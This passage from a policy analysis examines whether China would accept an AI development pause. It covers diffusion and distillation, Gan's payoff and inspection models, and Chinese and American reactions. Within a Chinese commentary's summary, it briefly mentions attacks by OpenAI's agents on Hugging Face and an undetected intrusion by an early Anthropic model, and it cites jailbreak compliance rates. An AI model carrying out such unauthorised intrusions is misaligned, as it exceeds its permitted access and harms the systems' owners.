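
Chinese labs also appear to handle this stage well. Moonshot turned K3 into the much stronger K3.1 Pro in about three months through post-training alone. That speed suggests a two-year delay is too pessimistic for programming and tool use, where tests are easy to run and answers are easy to check. It is weaker evidence for abilities where practice tasks are scarce or feedback is slow.

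### How to measure the diffusion share

*America First*, a newsletter essay on Kimi K3, accepts that the model borrowed something from US models but asks how anyone could quantify the relative contributions. Gan likewise says the calibration needs empirical measurements.

If diffusion is important, the formula implies that Chinese models should improve faster when the gap is wider. A researcher could test this by plotting how fast the best Chinese models improve against the size of the gap. The slope of the line would be δ, and its value at a gap of zero would be the rate of improvement from the labs' own research.

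Existing scores are too noisy to measure how much the follower speeds up as the gap widens. On the release dates of the leading Chinese models in 2026, the gap varied between 5.2 and 9.2 points. With a δ of 13 percent, a gap four points wider should speed up the follower by about half a point a month, but Epoch's 90 percent interval for K3 alone is five points wide. Measuring the effect would take years of releases or a much larger change in the gap.

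The summer of 2026 was a small test of a frozen frontier. The public US frontier did not advance for more than two months after Claude Fable 5. When Moonshot announced K3, it was 5.2 points behind Fable 5. If Fable 5 had remained the frontier, the simple version of Gan's model would have predicted a gap of nearly three points by 23 October, but K3.1 Pro came within about half a point of Fable 5. That is faster than expected for a follower with 80 percent diffusion. However, the difference is within the error of the scores, and Moonshot could also have learned from newer US models released in the meantime.

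To isolate the effect of distillation, a lab could train two copies of the same base model with equal compute, one with a US model's answers and one without, and then run the full course of reinforcement learning on both. The difference in their final scores would show what distillation still adds after reinforcement learning. This experiment wouldn't measure the effects of copied methods and hired staff, which are also part of diffusion. Researchers could estimate the value of copied methods by removing them from a model one at a time, as Gundlach and colleagues did with small models.

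US companies also have records of which accounts collected which answers, and when. Comparing these with the release dates of Chinese models could show whether a lab's models improved mainly in the skills it had distilled, and whether progress slowed after the US company closed the accounts. The new chip rule may similarly help measure how much labs' own research contributes, since some labs could lose rented chips while keeping whatever access to US models they have.

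## What parity would be worth to China

Even if Chinese labs could match a frozen frontier within about a year, Beijing would have to accept limits and inspections in return for the chance to catch up. It would compare that deal with what it expects from carrying on without a pause.

### The argument for a cheap pause

A pause would be cheap, or even attractive, for China if five things were true:

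1. Without a limit, the Chinese lag would persist or grow.
2. The limit lets Chinese labs climb while the leaders wait.
3. The labs keep the means of climbing: chips, published methods and access to US models.
4. Equal models under a limit are worth more to Beijing than its prospects in an open race.
5. The United States keeps to the limit.

Chinese labs stayed roughly four to eight months behind the frontier through 2026, and since November's chip rule some people in the Chinese industry expect the lag to grow. A country that expects to stay behind gives up less by agreeing to a freeze than one that expects to win.

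Chinese labs could catch up under a capability ceiling but not under a standstill. Under a compute cap, only labs that can afford a training run at the cap could do so. Under a one-sided halt, China gives up nothing, so the argument is obviously right, but Beijing has nothing to agree to.

The American proposals are weakest on how Chinese labs would catch up. Amodei's September essay combined a slower pace with tighter controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and distillation. The Chinese news site Guancha highlighted this combination in *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), whose title complains that Americans drag China into the debate whether or not they want to slow AI development. It reported that Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed. A slowdown on those terms is meant to prevent the convergence that would make a pause attractive to Beijing.

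American compliance is also doubtful. The day after the essay appeared, President Trump played down calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Even if a later president signed an agreement, Beijing would need to know that US companies weren't improving models in secret.

There is no factual answer to how much parity is worth to China compared with an open race, but a simple model shows what the answer depends on.

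### Gan's payoff formula

Gan describes a game in which two countries each choose to pause or to advance. The value of each outcome to a country depends on whether it survives, how much control over AI it ends up with, and what it has spent:

value of a pause that both keep = (1 − p₀) × (Y + χZ) − d

value of a race = (1 − p₂) × (Y + χZ) − c

Y is the value of survival to the country, regardless of who controls AI. Z is the additional value of full control, and χ is the share of control the country gets, from 0 to 1. The probability of a catastrophe is p₀ if both countries pause and p₂ if both race. A catastrophe destroys both Y and Z. Pausing reduces the country's payoff by d, and racing reduces it by c.

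Gan sets Y = 1, Z = 4, p₀ = 0.1, p₂ = 0.4, d = 0.2 and c = 0.8 for both countries, and gives each country half of the control. With these values, a pause is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1.0. The units are arbitrary, and Gan states that the choice of Y and Z is not based on evidence.

The following example is an illustration made with Gan's formula, not a result of the paper. It keeps all the values except the shares of control, which become 0.35 for China and 0.65 for the United States. China's value for a standstill is

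0.9 × (1 + 0.35 × 4) − 0.2 = 1.96

and its value for a race is

0.6 × (1 + 0.35 × 4) − 0.8 = 0.64

A pause in Gan's game leaves the two countries' shares unchanged, which fits a standstill. For a capability ceiling, we can instead assume that China reaches it and their shares become equal.

| Outcome | China | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.64 | 1.36 | 2.00 |
| Standstill | 1.96 | 3.04 | 5.00 |
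| Ceiling that ends in equal shares | 2.50 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| Gain from the standstill over the race | 1.32 | 1.68 | 3.00 |
| Gain from the ceiling over the race | 1.86 | 1.14 | 3.00 |

Both countries prefer either kind of limit to a race. Convergence moves 0.54 in expected value from the United States to China and leaves the total unchanged. That figure is the shift in control (0.15) times the value of control (4) times the chance of survival (0.9).

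Parity accounts for less than a third of China's gain from the ceiling. The lower risk of catastrophe contributes 0.72, and the money China no longer spends on racing contributes 0.60. If Beijing thought a race and a pause each carried a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, its gain from a standstill would fall to 0.60 and its gain from a ceiling to 1.14. Parity would then account for almost half of the gain from the ceiling.

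The example also overstates China's gain from the ceiling, because it includes only the low cost of pausing. Chinese labs would still have to train better models to reach the ceiling. If that cost as much as racing, China's gain would be 1.26, slightly less than from a standstill. The true cost is probably lower, because the labs would be aiming for a fixed target that others had already reached.

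### The chance to overtake

A race might go better for China than its present position suggests. Hu Xijin (胡锡进), a former editor-in-chief of the nationalist newspaper Global Times, argues in *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* ("Amodei wants to turn an AI frontier slowdown into a cage for China's AI development", 2026) that time favours China. He puts the lag at only three to six months and points to cheap Chinese models in use across many industries. He also expects US companies to face limits on electricity and opposition from local residents.

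Applying the formula gives the share of control that China would have to expect from a race before it preferred racing to a pause. The next table lists these shares. The risk of catastrophe under a pause stays at 10 percent, and a standstill leaves China with a 35 percent share.

| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Share needed to prefer racing to a standstill | Share needed to prefer racing to a ceiling with equal shares |
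|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 67% |
| 20% | 61% | 78% |
| 30% | 74% | 93% |
| 40% | 90% | No share is enough |

At Gan's risk of 40 percent, even a guaranteed Chinese victory would be worth only 2.2, less than the 2.5 from equal shares under a ceiling. But if Beijing saw no extra danger in racing, it would reject a ceiling once it expected to win slightly more than half of the control. Its choice therefore depends at least as much on how dangerous it thinks racing is as on its confidence in its labs.

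The value of parity to China also depends on how long the pause lasts. The AI Futures Project does not expect China to make advanced chips in large numbers before the early 2030s, so a short pause in 2027 would end too soon. A pause that lasted into the 2030s would give China time to build them, and it could then enter a renewed race at a smaller disadvantage. If the Chinese government expected its own industry to improve, it might therefore prefer a long pause to a short one.

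### Parity without equal power

Under a capability ceiling, the US would keep its ninefold lead in compute and could run many more copies of an equally good model. Assuming equal shares of control is therefore optimistic. If catching up raised China's share only from 0.35 to 0.40, parity would be worth 0.18 in the example, a third of the earlier figure.

China would also need the ceiling to last long enough for its labs to catch up. In the simple version of Gan's catch-up model, they would still be about two months behind after half a year. If Washington ended the agreement at that point, or persuaded others to turn the ceiling into a standstill, China would have accepted the limit without getting parity. A 50% chance of this would halve the expected value of parity, from 0.54 to 0.27.

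Beijing would have similar worries about where negotiators set the ceiling. If it were just below the best US models and companies could keep the models they already had, Chinese labs could reach the ceiling but never parity. A demand for "the right to build up to parity", which a reader raised in the discussion of Plan A, would have to cover parity with those existing US models, including the unreleased ones.

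Parity could end soon after the pause, unless China had used the time to get more chips. Once Chinese labs reached the ceiling, they would have no stronger American models to learn from, though this would not matter much until the ceiling lifted. US labs could then use their extra chips to pull ahead again. By Parrack's estimate of research speeds, they could be almost six months ahead after one year. Copying would reduce that lead, but Chinese labs would be followers again.

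### Inspectors in Chinese data centres

In Gan's game, both countries also pay for inspections that might discover a secret advance. The more a country stands to gain from cheating, the more intensive the inspections have to be. With equal shares and 12 months to respond to a secret advance, inspections just intensive enough to deter cheating use up 0.86 of each country's gain of 1.5.

Unequal shares make this harder. With a share of 0.35, China gains less from complying with a standstill, so it has more reason to cheat. By Gan's method, inspections strong enough to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by 1.49. That is more than the 1.32 China would gain from the standstill, so it would refuse to join.

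A ceiling with equal shares would do better on the same assumptions. Each country would lose about 1.08 to inspections, and China's net gain would be 0.78. But assuming 12 months' notice becomes too generous as China catches up. Gan points out that if two countries are equally capable, one that cheats by advancing in secret is ahead at once. The amount of notice then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive.

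These amounts cover the resources used for monitoring but not the loss of secrecy. Inspectors who counted chips could find out how many China had smuggled in and how many it could make, and they would also learn where the data centres were. Hu says in an earlier commentary, *美方极力想窒息中国，自己却突然大岔气了* (2026), that a former White House official now at an American think tank has discussed preventive military strikes on Chinese data centres. Chinese officials who took such a threat seriously would hesitate to hand over a list of locations.

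In the example, American cheating would leave China only slightly worse off than a race would. Gan's formula gives China 0.60 if it pauses while the United States secretly advances, and 0.64 if both race. The two values are close because a race with a 40 percent risk of catastrophe is worth very little to the weaker side. If Beijing put that risk at 20 percent, a race would be worth 1.12. China would then accept a ceiling only if it saw at least a 27 percent chance that the United States would keep to it, before counting the cost of inspections.

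### What Chinese leaders said before September 2026

Chinese leaders had called for AI safety well before the American proposals, but usually alongside calls for more development. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car and said that a driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai. He wanted common rules and wider access to the technology, but neither his speech nor Ding's called for a pause.

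China's official tone was more defensive by September 2026, when US agencies had just accused six Chinese companies of distillation. On 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China had always supported developing AI for good and firmly opposed attempts to distort facts and smear the country, according to Guancha. Amodei's proposal therefore came during a dispute over whether Chinese companies had made their progress honestly.

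### Reactions to the September calls

When reporters asked about the essay on 14 September, Mao's colleague Guo Jiakun said all parties should work together on AI and warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". In the remarks ABC News quotes, he neither offered nor refused to slow down. ABC News also reported that the head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, so Beijing's security officials evidently consider those risks real.

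A harsher commentary in the state-run Global Times on 13 September, *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), describes Amodei's plan as a Cold War script. According to the newspaper, he wanted to choke China's AI industry first, widen the gap, and only then negotiate a conditional joint slowdown. The commentary accepts that loss of control over AI is a problem for all of humanity, but argues that setting a pace without China is pointless while the United States tries to contain it.

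Hu Xijin made nearly the same distinction. He believes Amodei sincerely wants to reduce the risks of AI, but thinks he also wants to hold back Chinese competition, which a slowdown on his terms would do. In Hu's view, AI is still embedded in geopolitics, not the other way round, so Chinese readers should ask how Washington would use a slowdown before they ask whether it is wise.

*“AI要减速”是美国人的阴谋，我们千万要警惕* (2026), a commentary by He Yi (何毅) that China's state broadcaster published the same day, calls the slowdown an American plot in its headline, but the text is more moderate. He Yi asks whether the US companies want to hold back rivals and make it harder for newcomers to enter the market. He also describes the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, an earlier one on the software service RubyGems, and an intrusion by an early Anthropic model that went unnoticed for months. He concludes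 that AI safety has turned from a future risk into a present problem.

Later that week, Global Times published two longer articles in English. In Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Chinese experts say that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate want to contain China. The experts recommend more coordination among the major economies. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the calls to the companies' wish to protect their market dominance, and points out that they were still adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares.

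These articles come from state outlets with a political purpose, and a government that hoped to gain from a pause might hide its interest to bargain for better terms. Still, the objections closely fit the argument by premises. The commentators complain that the plan would preserve the American lead over China and cut off its access to chips and distillation. They say much less against slowing down itself, and they don't discuss a ceiling that would let China catch up, because Amodei hadn't offered one.

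Analysts outside the Chinese government reached similar conclusions. Lian Jye Su of the technology research group Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by US companies and called AI a "core sovereignty capability", according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Beijing had also quietly released its own updated AI risk framework, according to the same article. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked ABC News what cooperation would look like if the United States wanted China's help on frontier safety while restricting its access to frontier compute.

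### The Xi-Trump summit

Xi Jinping met Trump at the White House on 24 September. They started a government dialogue on AI but did not resolve their technology competition, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The new Super Intelligence Dialogue was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

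The Trump-Xi summit put no limits on AI development. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Xi publicly called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump intended to leave regulation of advanced AI unchanged. The two sides agreed to discuss a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were no specific new AI developments.

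Xi's phrase is compatible with a capability ceiling, but also with almost any other policy on AI safety, so we can't infer from it whether he would accept inspectors or a slower pace. The dialogue could explore this, but its status was unclear by December. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng apparently held no follow-up meeting on the subject at the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*).

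### Scholars in Hong Kong

The clearest Chinese statements against slowing down came from a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. The speakers were senior advisers and academics, who are closer to policy than newspaper columnists but don't speak for the government.

Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. "Development is paramount," he said, in remarks that Kanchwala quotes from the South China Morning Post. Gao didn't want regulators to curb progress because of a single concern. He would restrict only systems that could exceed the limits of their design or rewrite their own goals.

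This position leaves some room for a ceiling. A rule against systems that can rewrite their own goals would limit one dangerous ability and let Chinese labs catch up in all the others. It would restrict the US labs first if they were closer to building such systems. But Gao gave no test for when a system had crossed the line, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, warned that companies might not know in advance which model would cross it.

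Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules exist alongside constant innovation. He asked for mandatory incident reporting and wanted the two governments to agree on what counts as an incident, but he didn't propose that anyone stop building better models.

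Xinhua, the official news agency, doesn't mention the dispute about pace in its account of the forum, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (2026). It quotes Harry Shum (沈向洋), chair of the host university's council, who said the question about AI had moved from what it can do to what it should do. He wanted to turn general principles into clear laws, responsibilities and practical standards.

### Is Beijing racing for general intelligence?

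The payoff example assumes that control over advanced AI is worth four times as much to China as everything else it would lose in a catastrophe. Many American arguments for racing make a similar assumption about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. But Beijing may have different priorities. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) argues that Chinese developers compete on other kinds of progress because of government policy and constraints on their industry.

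Official policy offers some support for this. The "AI Plus" plan that China's State Council issued in August 2025 is mainly about spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life. It sets targets for how widely people use smart devices and AI agents, but no date for AGI. Hu describes the same approach when he compares American AI to a huge head on a weak body and says Chinese AI grows together with factories, power grids and hospitals. He says China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025 and expects more than 900 million in 2026.

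The leading companies talk differently. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain to come and was only the first step toward superintelligence. Their spending also suggests that they are aiming for the frontier. A company that wanted only cheap models for factories would have little reason to train one with 2.8 trillion parameters, as Moonshot did, or to look for Nvidia chips in Europe. Hu's image may partly be a consolation for having fewer chips. Probably the labs want to reach the frontier, and the government supports them but puts more weight on practical use.

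If full control were worth only 1 to China instead of 4, and everything else in the example stayed the same, moving from a share of 0.35 to equal shares would be worth about 0.14 under the formula, down from 0.54. The loss from giving up a chance to overtake would shrink in the same proportion.

A race would also become pointless for China, since it would be worth only 0.01, compared with 0.60 for staying out while the United States advanced. An agreed ceiling with equal shares would be worth 1.15, which is 0.55 more than staying out. That gain is smaller than the 0.86 that inspections subtract from each country's payoff in Gan's original example. Beijing might then prefer a less burdensome arrangement, such as the incident reports that Gong asked for, and let its companies keep following the frontier.

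## Why the same convergence troubles Washington

If catching up gave China a larger share of control over AI, most of the increase would come from the United States' share. American opponents of a pause accept the forecast that Chinese labs would catch up, and therefore treat it as a reason to refuse a pause.

### "A gift to China"

President Trump rejected the September calls within days and described the people asking for a slowdown as a negative force (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also said the United States must keep its lead over China (CNA, 2026, *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount*). Garekar (2026) writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies see AI as a contest with China and dismiss the safety warnings as overblown or self-serving. Garekar expects neither significant safety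 legislation nor global cooperation before a major incident.

In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that Amodei's plan would threaten both ways to win the AI race, by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. The plan requires that owners be able to withdraw a dangerous model, which is impossible once the public has downloaded its weights. American companies would then leave the open-weight market to Qwen, which users downloaded three billion times in six months.

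The point about open weights is a fair criticism of the plan, but it has little to do with convergence at the frontier. China already leads in open models, and Alibaba has not released the weights of its best model. The point about superintelligence is the real objection to a pause, but it is strongest against a one-sided halt, which Amodei did not propose.

### A lead of 12 to 24 months

Four months before Amodei asked for a slowdown, his company, Anthropic, warned against letting China catch up. Its *2028* (2026) describes two futures. In one, Washington has tightened its chip controls and curbed distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it has done neither, and Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones.

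Anthropic gives several reasons to fear near-parity. If a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos Preview first, Beijing would have had first access to a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks. A close race would also push companies to release models without careful testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic also thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead.

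The argument about testing matters even to someone who doesn't care which country wins. Anthropic supports it with evidence that Chinese labs are less careful. Only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. Some of this is out of date, since DeepSeek now has a risk framework that restricts the release of its strongest models.

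The proposed remedy is to cut off Chinese labs' access to chips and distillation. Chhabra (2025) had already told the Senate, on behalf of Anthropic, that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic repeated its call for tighter controls in July. One loophole the company wanted closed was Chinese labs' use of data centres abroad, which the November chip rule now restricts.

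A lead of one or two years would be two to four times the present one, and it could create new dangers. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but warns that an overwhelming American lead could convince Beijing that its time to act is running out. The essay cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which suggested that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent. Bauschard also asks what the lead would consist of, since a country can be ahead on benchmarks but behind in robotics or manufacturing, and a gap matters militarily only if it changes what one side can do to the other.

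### Slowing down by the length of the lead

In his September essay, Amodei accepts much of the objection and designs his proposed slowdown around it. According to Bauschard's summary, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese projects. If they slowed down more than that, China could pull ahead, and Amodei fears it could then dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones.

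Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety work before models reach critical capability levels. The measured lag is about four to eight months, so American companies would use up their lead well before they had gained a year. The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wanted in May would be about enough, though Chinese labs would have caught up by the end of a slowdown that used all of it. Amodei's plan therefore needs either a much wider lead first or China's participation.

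In November, Amodei said the United States should try to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomed the White House's agreement with Beijing on a hotline for reporting incidents. He repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

Leavy objects that this position helps China, while Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War. The two halves of Amodei's policy fit together from an American point of view, because tighter controls lengthen the lead and a longer lead allows a longer slowdown. But they offer Beijing little, because China would have to slow down and would remain short of chips.

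### A lead in months or a lead in chips

Parrack argues that the United States can accept a lead of fewer months because its real advantage is compute. Parrack defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed while companies continue to deploy AI.

Slowing down might not even delay progress much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months, and a steadier pace could avoid some of these setbacks. The present US lead is also unreliable, since China could erase much of it overnight by stealing model weights or research secrets. Companies could use a slower period to improve their security.

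A leading US lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Suppose the Chinese lab uses half of its chips for research. The US lab could match that research compute with 14 percent of its chips, or double it with 29 percent. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, doubling the compute would make progress about 1.4 times as fast. The US lab would then extend its lead and still have 71 percent of its chips for customers, safety and security. Parrack expects that even if the two countries' models became equally good, the United States would have enough AI workers to put several defenders against every Chinese attacker.

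Parrack considers three objections, and each of them tests how much the compute advantage is worth.

**China might pool its compute when the US can't.** CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that concentrated compute matters more than national totals, and that China has enough chips to match the leading American training runs, which use about 100,000. If pooling reduced the US lab's compute advantage from 3.5 times to between 1.5 and 2, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, its research would be only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as China's. But pooling adds no chips, so China would have even fewer left for deployment. Pooling enough chips would also get harder over time. CSIS expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue.

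**Export controls might fail.** This would undermine the argument more seriously, because Parrack's case rests on the chip advantage. China is unlikely to close the gap soon with its own chips. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The greater danger is that American chips reach Chinese labs through sales, smuggling or rented data centres. This could happen whether or not US labs slowed down, but it would hurt the US more after a slowdown, because the lead in models might already be gone.

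**The US might accidentally fall behind.** Its chips should then help it recover. If a US lab fell three months behind a Chinese lab but did research 1.9 times as fast, it would catch up in about three and a half months. But the 1.9 figure assumes that both labs have equally capable models. If the Chinese lab had the better model, it would also have better AI researchers, so recovery would take longer.

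Gan's simulations support Parrack on this last point. In one, China secretly advances during a 36-month pause, and the United States restarts only at the end. China takes the lead, but the United States is still first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. This result depends on Gan's assumption that China's own research is very weak.

Parrack and Anthropic disagree mainly about what could happen during those months. The United States can tolerate losing a temporary lead if the lead only means earlier sales, but if it means several months of attacks on American networks that nobody can defend against, having more chips later may not repair the damage.

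### Less time to respond

An agreement binding both countries would avoid a one-sided halt, but each would worry that the other was cheating. Gan calls the time a country has to respond to a rival's secret advance its "response window". For the United States, this is the time a secret Chinese programme would need to reach the frozen American frontier, minus any delay in restarting American research.

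Both sides keep adding chips during the pause, so a programme that starts later has more compute and needs less time. In Gan's main case, the window shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months one year in and 5.7 months two years in, while the visible gap between the two countries' models stays the same.

A shorter window makes inspections more expensive. Gan assumes that inspectors discover a secret programme at random, at an average rate of m discoveries per month. Their chance of finding it within a window of w months is

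chance of detection = 1 − e^(−mw)

In the example, complying is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating successfully is worth 3.2, and getting caught in time is worth 1.0. A country therefore has no reason to cheat if the chance of detection is at least

(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32 percent

With a 12-month window, this takes 0.032 discoveries per month, or about one every 31 months. As the window shrinks, inspectors have to find a secret programme sooner, and the cost takes up more of each country's gain of 1.5 from the agreement:

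| Months into the pause | Response window | Cost of inspections | What remains of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain runs out when the window falls to 6.9 months, in month 18.9. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8. From then on, the planned end of the 36-month pause would come before a secret programme could catch up. If inspections cost twice as much, neither country would sign.

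The date also depends on other assumptions. The agreement would last only until month 10.9 if the United States needed two months to restart its research, or if compute doubled every three months instead of every six. An agreement that also stopped both countries from adding chips would keep the window from shrinking.

Gan's 12-month starting point is probably too generous, because the known compute ratios suggest that diffusion supplies less than the assumed 81 percent of Chinese labs' progress. If it supplied 61 percent, the agreement would last only until month 8, and at 41 percent only until month 2.5. Whether a pause was possible at all would then depend on making inspections cheaper.

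Washington might also want more than a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat. That chance is enough to deter a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would go undetected 68 percent of the time. Reducing that figure to 10 percent would cost 5.2 at the start of the pause, more than three times what each country gains from the agreement.

On the other hand, Gan assumes the cheating country can run its whole research programme in secret. If inspectors could account for most of its chips, the country could secretly use only the rest, and the window would be longer.

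### If the two sides are already equal

Once Chinese labs caught up under a capability ceiling, any secret advance would put the cheating country ahead. The response window as Gan first defines it would be zero, and no amount of inspection could deter cheating.

Gan therefore asks how large a lead would have to be before it was decisive, measured in months of progress at full speed. For two countries with equal models and equal compute, the answers are:

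| Lead that would be decisive | Agreement lasts until |
|---|---|
| 6 months | Never starts |
| 9 months | Month 5.7 |
| 12 months | Month 12.4 |
| 18 months | Month 22.8 |

China would still have less compute after reaching parity. By Gan's formula, a US lab would need six months to gain a six-month lead in secret, while a Chinese lab with 3.5 times less compute would need about ten. Washington would therefore have about four more months to respond to Chinese cheating than Beijing would have to respond to American cheating. Parity would remove America's head start but leave it with the longer warning time, and China would have more reason to insist on intrusive inspections.

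### Terms that could divide the gain

Several proposals would let the two countries share the benefits of a pause more evenly, or at least make a pause easier for Washington to accept.

tilmanr and Schaeffer would start by closing off distillation, which Anthropic also wants. In Gan's simulations, halving diffusion allows the United States to pause for 15.2 months instead of 12 without losing its lead. If it uses the extra time for safety research, the risk of catastrophe falls from 29 to 18 percent. A slower American frontier would also leave Chinese labs with weaker models to distill or steal, as the AI Futures Project points out. But these gains go to Washington at Beijing's expense. China might still accept such terms if a ceiling left it free to climb through its own research.

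*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. It says the United States should instead be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal in which both sides slow down. Amodei, by contrast, would keep export controls in place while seeking cooperation. A threat gives Beijing a reason to sign a deal only if Washington would drop the threat in return.

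A limit on research compute would let the United States keep the benefit of its chips. Larsen and Dean propose that AI companies disclose how they use their compute, that independent auditors check the figures, and that companies shift chips from capability research to serving customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by a year. They would use that year to set up a more durable arrangement such as Plan A.

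The cap happens to be close to the 14 percent that a US lab would need to match a Chinese lab's research. But if China pooled its chips and reduced the US advantage to 1.5 to 2 times, the Chinese project would do research 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as the capped US lab. The cap would then be safe for Washington only if China accepted one too.

Gan also compares rules that the United States might adopt alone while China races. In each case, the United States stays ahead until it builds AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The middle column assumes the danger from both countries ends at that point, and the last column assumes China's development continues.

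| US rule | Risk if the US success ends the danger | Risk if China continues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly limit on risk | 97% | 99% |
| Research must use an older model | 87% | 97% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |

The ranking of the policies is more interesting than the risk levels, which depend on an assumed 75 percent risk from American development at full speed and on Chinese safety research advancing half as fast. Requiring researchers to use an older model, which resembles Amodei's speed limit, raises the global risk in the middle column. It slows the United States late in the process, when models are most dangerous, and lets a less careful competitor get close. This result may not apply to a wait of only 60 to 90 days. Limiting research compute spreads the delay over the whole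 period and does much better.

Plan A would instead pause well above today's frontier, at the level of top human experts, which the scenario reaches in 2035. American companies could keep improving their models until then, while Chinese companies caught up.

Plan A's pause at that level is supposed to last five years, much longer than the agreement in Gan's example. Gan suggests extending such an agreement by requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research and letting inspectors verify it. This makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, without changing either country's share of control. In the example, it extends the agreement from month 18.9 to month 25.5 if the extra checks cost nothing. Any added cost shortens the extension, and a 27 percent rise in inspection costs would cancel it.
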